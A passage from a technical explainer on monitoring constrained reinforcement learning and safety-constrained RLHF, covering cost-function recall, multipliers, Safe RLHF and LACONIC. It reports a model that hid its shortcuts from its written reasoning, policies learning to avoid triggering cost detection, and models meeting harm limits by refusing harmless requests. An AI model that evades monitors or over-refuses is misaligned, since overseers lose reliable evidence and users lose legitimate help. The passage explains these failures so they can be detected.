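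The penalty applied to the model's written reasoning rather than to the shortcuts it took, which were the actual harm. Before training, the reasoning was a fairly good guide to that harm, since the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts there. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise a model's reasoning. Keeping the reasoning out of training helps preserve it as evidence.

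### Checking the recorded cost against outside evidence

The signs of shortcuts in the solutions were a second measure of harm. Without them, the penalty would have looked like a success. A second measure is most useful if it comes from a different source, such as another sensor, repair records, complaints or an inspection of the finished work. A second model trained on the same labels as the first will probably make many of the same mistakes.

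Developers also have to keep the second measure out of the reward and the update of λ. They must not use it to choose settings or checkpoints either, because that favours runs in which it happens to underestimate the harm. If they later add it to the recorded cost to repair a gap, they need a new outside measure.

People labeling a random sample of episodes can find harms that no automatic measure detects. The sample must include episodes that the cost function did not flag. For example, if it flagged 200 of 10,000 episodes, people could label all 200 and 300 chosen at random from the other 9,800.

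| Group | Episodes | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 300 | 6 | 196 |

The cost function then detects an estimated 150/(150 + 196) = 43% of the harmful episodes, a share known as its recall. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six episodes. The 95% interval for the number of missed episodes runs from about 70 to 420, so recall could be from about a quarter to two thirds. Labelling only the flagged episodes would have shown that 75% of the flags were correct, but not how many harmful episodes were missed.

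Labels contain mistakes too. If the labellers marked 1% of harmless episodes as harmful, about three of the six episodes labelled harmful in the unflagged sample would be false alarms. A second person can check those six quickly, but would have to review the rest of the sample to find harmful episodes that the labellers missed.

When harm is very rare, a random sample may not contain any. Developers can instead run the cost function on a collection of cases already known to be harmful and count how many it detects. This takes so little compute that they can repeat it after every change to the cost function. The collection has to include the kinds of harm that the current policy could cause, so it helps to add cases from several stages of training. A function that detects most of these cases may still miss a new kind of harm.

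A learned cost model needs the same test separately, because it can miss events that the recorded cost includes. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* acknowledges that nobody has yet measured its model's recall on steps when a StarCraft soldier dies. It proposes measuring recall on stored episodes held out of training, and also comparing predicted with real cost over 14 steps.

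The opposite test uses cases known to be safe and counts how many the function flags. Even a small share of false alarms matters when harm is rare. Let p be the share of harmful episodes, s the recall and f the share of safe episodes flagged. The recorded violation rate is

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

With p = 1%, s = 90% and f = 5%, q is 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded violations are false alarms. A policy that did no harm would still have a recorded rate of 5%. A limit of 3% would therefore look unreachable unless the policy also gave up some harmless behaviour.

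Solving for p gives an estimate of the true rate of harm,

p = (q − f)/(s − f),

but only if s and f still apply to the current policy. Suppose the recorded rate falls from 5.85% to 5% during training. With the original s and f, the formula gives a true rate of zero. But the recorded rate would also be 5% if harm stayed at 1% and recall fell from 90% to 5%. Developers therefore need to measure recall again during training, especially after λ has risen.

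Comparing the logged cost with its possible range is an easy check. On one StarCraft map with ten soldiers per team, a baseline's average cost was logged as 10.11, although at most ten soldiers can be lost or left over. The excess is too small to affect the paper's comparisons, but it shows that the logged number is not exactly the intended count. A value below the possible minimum would be a similar warning.

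### When measures of harm disagree, and when they agree

When the recorded cost and a second measure disagree, at least one of them is not tracking the harm, or they are tracking different harms. The disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong.

| Recorded cost | Second measure | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays level | Narrow or avoidable cost, or an insensitive second measure | Test both measures on known harmful cases |
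| Falls | Rises | Avoidable cost, a shift towards unrecorded harm, or a rise that would have happened anyway | Compare with a run without the constraint |
| Stays high | Falls | Broad cost, or a second measure that misses some harm | Label a sample of flagged episodes |
| Falls | Falls | Less harm, or a weakness that both measures share | Label episodes that neither measure flagged |

Comparing the cost function's recall in runs with and without the constraint helps to show why it misses harm. If it misses the same kinds of harm in both runs, it is too narrow. If it detects most harm in the unconstrained run but much less in the constrained one, the policy has probably learned to avoid triggering it. The policy could also have changed in some other way that the function wasn't designed for, so people need to look at the missed cases.

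A tighter limit can compensate for a cost function that misses a constant share of all harm. But if the policy can cause harm without the cost being recorded, a tighter limit raises λ and so increases the incentive to avoid detection. In the constructed run, the vehicle hid exactly λ units of cost. The better remedy for avoidable detection is to repair the cost function, or to base it on the outcome itself instead of a sign that usually accompanies it.

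Agreement is harder to interpret because two measures may miss the same cases. If each misses 20% of harmful episodes, both miss 4% when their misses are independent and 20% when they miss the same episodes. Suppose the cost function finds 150 harmful episodes and the second measure finds 120, all confirmed by people, with 100 found by both. Together they have found 170. If their misses are independent, the estimated total is 150 × 120/100 = 180, so both have missed only 10. But the counts would be the same if there were another 200 harmful episodes of a kind that neither measure can detect.

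The measures may also agree only under the conditions in which people compared them. If λ was zero throughout, the policy had no incentive to avoid the recorded cost, so agreement is no evidence that the cost would stay accurate once the policy was penalized for it. Developers can check this in simulation by running the tightening test described earlier and comparing the measures again once the constraint binds.

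## Language-model training, with and without a multiplier

When developers train a language model under a safety constraint, the recorded cost is usually another model's estimate of how harmful each reply is. This estimate can miss harm or count harmless replies as harmful, so it needs the outside checks described above. In 2023, two research groups applied adaptive multipliers to this kind of training. One group limited harmful replies, and the other stopped models from over-optimizing imperfect scores of reply quality.

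### The constrained objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of replies. A reward model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. Each reply counts as one episode. Constrained RLHF adds a cost model that scores harmfulness. Chittepu and colleagues write the problem as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

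where x is a prompt, y a reply, r its helpfulness score and c its harmfulness score. The KL term measures drift from the starting model π_ref. It averages, over the new model's replies, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift counts against helpfulness.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, restate the known solution for a single reward. With r − λc as that reward, the best policy at a fixed λ is

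π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r − λc)/β).

The drift penalty changes what λ means. Suppose a harmful reply has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 1, a harmless reply has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0, and the starting model gives each half the time. With β = 0.5 and no limit on cost, the trained model gives the harmful reply 88% of the time. Keeping that share to 5% requires a λ of about 2.5, although the harmful reply is only 1 unit more helpful. The other 1.5 offsets the drift penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the even split. λ is therefore the slope of the full objective (helpfulness minus the drift penalty) and shouldn't be compared with the slope of helpfulness alone.

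### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or financial crime. They also ranked replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below zero.

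Because costs can be negative, very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If 20% of replies score 5 and the rest score −5, the average is −3, which meets a limit of −3 even though a fifth of the replies are harmful. Adding harmless prompts to the training mix can also lower the average. The log should include the share of replies above zero for each type of prompt.

| Round | Limit | Starting λ | Step size of λ | Cost model's accuracy at telling safe from unsafe |
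|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.9% |

Each round used a new cost model, so a limit of −3 may not have been equally strict in rounds 2 and 3.

The multiplier also follows an unusual rule,

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where J_C is a moving average of the cost and α is the step size. For small changes, each update lowers 1/λ by about α(J_C − d). If the cost stays 2 below the limit and α is 0.04, 1/λ rises by 0.08 per update. Starting from 1, λ is about 0.11 after 100 updates and never reaches zero. A steadily rising 1/λ is therefore the sign of a slack constraint here, not a λ of zero. If the cost instead stays 2 above the limit and nothing caps λ, it grows from 1 to about 5 in 11 updates and to more than 8,000 in 15. An unreachable limit would produce an explosion instead of the straight line that the plain rule gives.

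Dai and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, as some robotics programs do, and split the drift penalty equally between reward and cost. Before the division, the combined objective is

r − λc − (β/2)(1 + λ) × drift.

With their β of 0.1, the weight on drift is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.5 when λ is 9. Raising λ therefore also holds the model closer to its starting point, which can prevent the cost from falling below some minimum. In the two-reply example with β = 1, the share of harmful replies would never fall below 12%, however large λ became. A limit of 5% would look unreachable, although a smaller β would make it easy to meet. With β = 0.1, the minimum in that example is negligible.

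Dai and colleagues plot λ and the average cost for the first round, and report that λ was smaller once the model met the limit. This could mean that the constraint was slack, or that it was binding and the penalty had overshot. Their comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence of whether the constraint was binding. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, so the constraint had to counter a pressure towards harm. Weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adaptive multiplier did.

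Safe RLHF reports that by the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness. The limit could have been either binding or slack at that point, and an unconstrained run from the second round's model would help to settle which. The safety gain over all three rounds is clearer, because crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful but only 2.45% of the final model's. The cost model could not have measured a rate that low reliably, since in the third round it misclassified about one test reply in seven.

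### A multiplier for each part of the reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used multipliers for dialogue quality, not safety. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured the reply's overlap with the line a person had written, and another measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. Pushing either score past a certain point made the replies worse on separate measures of quality and diversity. The researchers used these turning points as limits on the scores, each with its own multiplier.

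The version with the best final results kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding both scores at their limits. A multiplier could then be negative, which pushed down a score that had gone too high. In such a log, a multiplier of zero means that the score needs no push in either direction, and the multiplier's sign shows which way training is pushing the score.

The paper also tests incorrect limits. Setting them 10% lower made early progress faster but the final evaluation worse. Setting them 10% higher also gave worse results, because training pushed the scores beyond the range in which they tracked quality. The separate evaluation revealed both errors, although it too used automatic measures rather than human ratings.

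In one published run, the multipliers and scores of another version oscillated widely. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that averaging can hide such swings. They also used low momentum for the multiplier, which otherwise stayed high for too long after the model had met a constraint.

### Later versions

Wei and colleagues trained without a cost model, using pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness or harm. They started from a model already trained with λ fixed at 2, then let λ adapt for 20 steps. λ rose while the estimated cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. Setting the ceiling on λ to 5, 10, 20 or 30 gave identical results to four decimal places with the same random seed, because λ never reached 5. This test takes little compute and can rule out a ceiling that is too low.

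They also trained the model at eight limits. Separate reward and cost models scored the results, so the limits and the harmlessness scores are in different units.

| Limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Helpfulness lost per unit of harmlessness, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.84 | 8.06 | |
| 1.28 | 3.02 | 6.36 | 0.78 |
| 1.26 | 5.07 | 5.30 | 0.51 |
| 1.24 | 7.40 | 4.06 | 0.53 |
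| 1.22 | 9.63 | 3.51 | 0.25 |
| 1.20 | 10.06 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| 1.18 | 11.23 | 1.97 | 0.34 |
| 1.16 | 12.23 | 1.45 | 0.52 |

Each tighter limit raised harmlessness and lowered helpfulness, so the limit affected what the model learned. The last column should rise steadily if each run found the best policy for its limit, but it fluctuates. These are single runs of 20 steps, probably too short and too noisy to measure the slope at a particular limit. The average loss over the whole range is 0.58.

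The final λ would be a poor guide to whether the constraint is slack in such short runs. Wei and colleagues use a step size of 1.789, so a cost that stayed 0.02 below the limit would lower λ by only about 0.7 in 20 steps. Starting from 2, λ would still be near 1.3.

Other recent work is mainly theoretical. One exception is *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which caps the multiplier and includes a small trial on a model with 70 million parameters, estimating the cost from a new batch of prompts in each round. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows several constraints, each with its own minimum level of performance. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as open-ended, so the limit covers discounted harm over many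 turns, and a log of single replies would not be enough to check it.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the strictest requirement. Every policy that runs during training must meet the harm limits, including altered copies used only to collect human feedback. Checking this requires a separate record of harm for each copy. The high-confidence constraints described earlier apply to the finished model instead.

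### LACONIC: a limit on length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, document a multiplier in detail, but their constraint limits the length of replies, not harm. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model for mathematical reasoning, to answer correctly with an average of at most 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The update is

λ ← clip(λ + η(L̄/B − 1), 0, Λ),

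where L̄ is the average length in the current batch, B is the budget and Λ is the ceiling. An average of 3,000 tokens raises λ by 0.5η. Once replies stay within the budget, λ falls to zero and training continues on correctness alone.

The ceiling stops the model from preferring short wrong answers to long correct ones. A correct answer of length L above the budget scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B, and a wrong answer within the budget scores 0. The correct answer scores higher as long as λ is below B/(L − B). For the longest reply allowed, L_max, this gives

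Λ = B/(L_max − B).

With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 1.

The multiplier is updated from the average length, but the policy is penalised only for tokens beyond the budget. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and half the replies have 1,000 tokens while half have 3,000, the average meets the budget and λ stays level, but the penalty still pushes the policy to shorten the long replies. The log should therefore include both the average length and the excess over the budget. Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, penalising only the excess lowers reward by at most B/L_max, which here is 50 percentage points of accuracy. They acknowledge that the bound is often loose.

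The plots show accuracy, length and λ at budgets from 1,000 to 2,000. In each case, the average length quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it. The table adds runs with λ fixed, including one at zero, and gives averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| λ fixed at 0 | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| λ fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
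| λ fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| λ fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive λ, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Adaptive λ, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With a budget of 2,000, replies were 52% shorter than the starting model's but only 29% shorter than those from the run with no length penalty (λ = 0). Much of the shortening would therefore have happened without the penalty, probably because training cut off every reply at about 4,000 tokens. The constraint still seems to have had a substantial effect. Accuracy was higher with the constraint, so the unconstrained run can't have found the most accurate policy for these tests.

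The training averages met both budgets, but the test averages exceeded them. The tests allowed replies of up to 32,000 tokens, and some of their problems were much harder. On the hardest test, the model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 3,976.

The fixed penalties also fail the slope test described earlier. In runs with a 1,000-token budget, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 shortened replies by 88 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. That is an accuracy loss of about 0.19 per 1,000 tokens cut, nearly 200 times the penalty. Chance or the difference between training and test problems could explain some of this, and so could group normalisation, which can magnify a tiny penalty.

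### Fixed penalties that act only above a limit

Some training programs have no adaptive multiplier to log. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d),

with λ fixed. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and some policy meets the limit, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. Otherwise its penalty would be larger than any reward it could gain. With rewards up to 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 takes a λ of 100. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice, which gives a weaker guarantee.

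With a fixed penalty, the share of updates in which the penalty is active can replace the multiplier's path. Suppose run A, where the limit is 6 and the right multiplier is 4, had a fixed penalty of 10. Below the limit, the reward pushes the speed up with a strength of 4. Above it, the penalty pushes the speed down with a net strength of 10 − 4 = 6. With small steps, the speed hovers around 6 and the penalty is active in 40% of updates. Multiplying 40% by 10 gives 4, the multiplier that an adaptive method would have found.

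| Share of updates with the penalty active | Average cost | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Below the limit | Slack |
| Steady, between zero and one | At the limit | Binding |
| Close to one | Above the limit | Unreachable limit, slow learning or a penalty that is too weak |

A penalty that is too weak leaves the cost above a reachable limit, just as a low ceiling on λ does. Noise can activate the penalty even when the constraint is slack. If the true cost is one standard error below the limit, the measured cost will exceed the limit in about 16% of batches.

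The log should also record the penalty's effective weight (its share of the policy gradient), both when the penalty is active and averaged over all updates. In the example with a penalty of 10, the share is 71% when the penalty is active and zero otherwise.

### Drift penalties and drift targets

A penalty on drift can keep a model safe even if nobody designed the penalty as a safety measure. Suppose the starting model gives the harmful reply in the earlier example 1% of the time. With no harm limit, training raises that share to 2.7% when β = 1 and to 6.9% when β = 0.5. A 5% limit on harmful replies would be slack in the first case and binding in the second. Removing the harm limit would not show that the drift penalty was keeping harmful replies rare, so a second reference run should lower β.

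Many programs adjust the coefficient to keep drift near a target. Moskovitz and colleagues describe a common rule,

β ← β(1 + η e), where e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2.

When training adjusts the penalty coefficient to keep drift near a target, the coefficient behaves like a multiplier on a drift limit. It has no fixed floor, but it never reaches zero because each decrease is a percentage of its current value. A coefficient that keeps falling suggests that the drift target is slack, and one that settles at a positive value suggests that it binds. Because each adjustment is clipped, the coefficient rises equally fast whether drift is twice the target or ten times the target. The log should therefore include the measured divergence as well as the coefficient.

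Average divergence can also stay small when a model changes greatly on 1% of prompts and hardly at all on the rest. Measuring divergence separately on safety-related prompts would show a large change there.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy differently. It steers the policy towards tokens supported by the reference data by assigning the lowest possible value to any other next token. This method has no multiplier to monitor, but the share of tokens that receive the lowest value would show how often the restriction applies.

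### Filtered data and examples of refusals

Developers can also change the training data, by removing dangerous material or adding examples of refusals. Wei and colleagues describe methods that use reward and cost models to regenerate or reorder pairs of replies before training on them. The number of examples changed measures the size of the intervention but not its effect, because the model might have learned the same behaviour without it.

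The comparison run should use the original data and otherwise match the filtered run, including the number of examples and training steps. If developers remove 5% of the data, they should therefore replace it with neutral material. Comparing the two runs' harmful replies and ordinary performance at several checkpoints then shows whether the filtering mattered and whether later training erased its effect.

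Dai and colleagues also trained a model on crowdworkers' single overall preferences instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. This clearly improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Because the comparison changed both the labels and the training objective, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the multiplier.

### Meeting the limit by refusing

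A language model can meet almost any limit on harmful replies by refusing every request. Harmfulness and helpfulness then both fall, and refusals of harmless requests rise. A less extreme model might refuse only requests that look dangerous, which is harder to notice. The table shows invented results for 1,000 prompts, of which 100 ask for harmful help, 850 are ordinary and 50 are harmless but look dangerous.

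| Model | Harmful replies | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless requests answered that look dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60 | 850 | 50 |
| Careful | 2 | 850 | 48 |
| Refuses whatever looks dangerous | 0 | 850 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third model has the best harm record of the useful models and answers 94% of all harmless requests. Its failure shows only in the last column, so the requests in that column need to be counted separately. XSTest, a published set of prompts, is useful for this because it pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones.

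In 2025, Wei and colleagues measured the first two signs at eight limits. As the limit tightened, the harmlessness score rose from 0.84 to 12.23 and the helpfulness score fell from 8.06 to 1.45. More frequent refusals could produce this pattern, but so could more careful, less detailed replies. Counting refusals of harmless prompts at each limit would help distinguish the two.

LACONIC (2026) reports an example of empty compliance in which the constraint was on length instead of harm. In one experiment, the researchers penalised every token, including those within the budget. A mathematics model then began to write replies of fewer than 10 tokens, far below its length limit, and its training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, and its final test accuracy was close to that of the standard method, so the final checkpoint alone would not have revealed the collapse.

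A flawed cost model can encourage refusals or penalise them. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, Safe RLHF's cost model scored a reply as unsafe although it refused to help with getting into government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to sensitivity to keywords and to the training comparisons, which require ranking one reply as worse even when both are safe. These comparisons can outnumber the safety labels, since five replies to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often the errors occur.

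Their own labelling rule could have the opposite effect. It marks any information that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so refusing a novelist who asks about a crime may be the safest option. Wei and colleagues likewise present a refusal to plan a bank robbery for a story as a good response. Developers can't measure unnecessary refusals consistently unless they decide before training which of these requests count as harmless.

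### What laboratories publish

Google's account of the accidental penalty on written reasoning, described earlier, gives safety-related rates from a laboratory's training run. The rates are from the start and end of training, so they don't show when the measures diverged or how often anyone checked them.

Outsiders also can't verify such rates without the sampled outputs and the rules or models that classified them. If a laboratory reports that harmful replies fell from 2% to 1%, the cause could be safer behaviour, a different mix of prompts or a classifier that missed more harm. Publishing the number of samples, the classifier's recall and the result at every checkpoint would help separate these explanations. A record of decisions, such as pausing or returning to an earlier checkpoint, would show whether the monitoring affected training.

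Dai and colleagues released the data and code for all three rounds of Safe RLHF, so other researchers can repeat the training and log the multiplier. Repeating a leading laboratory's largest run would take far more computing power, even if the laboratory released everything needed, so outsiders depend on the records it keeps and chooses to share.
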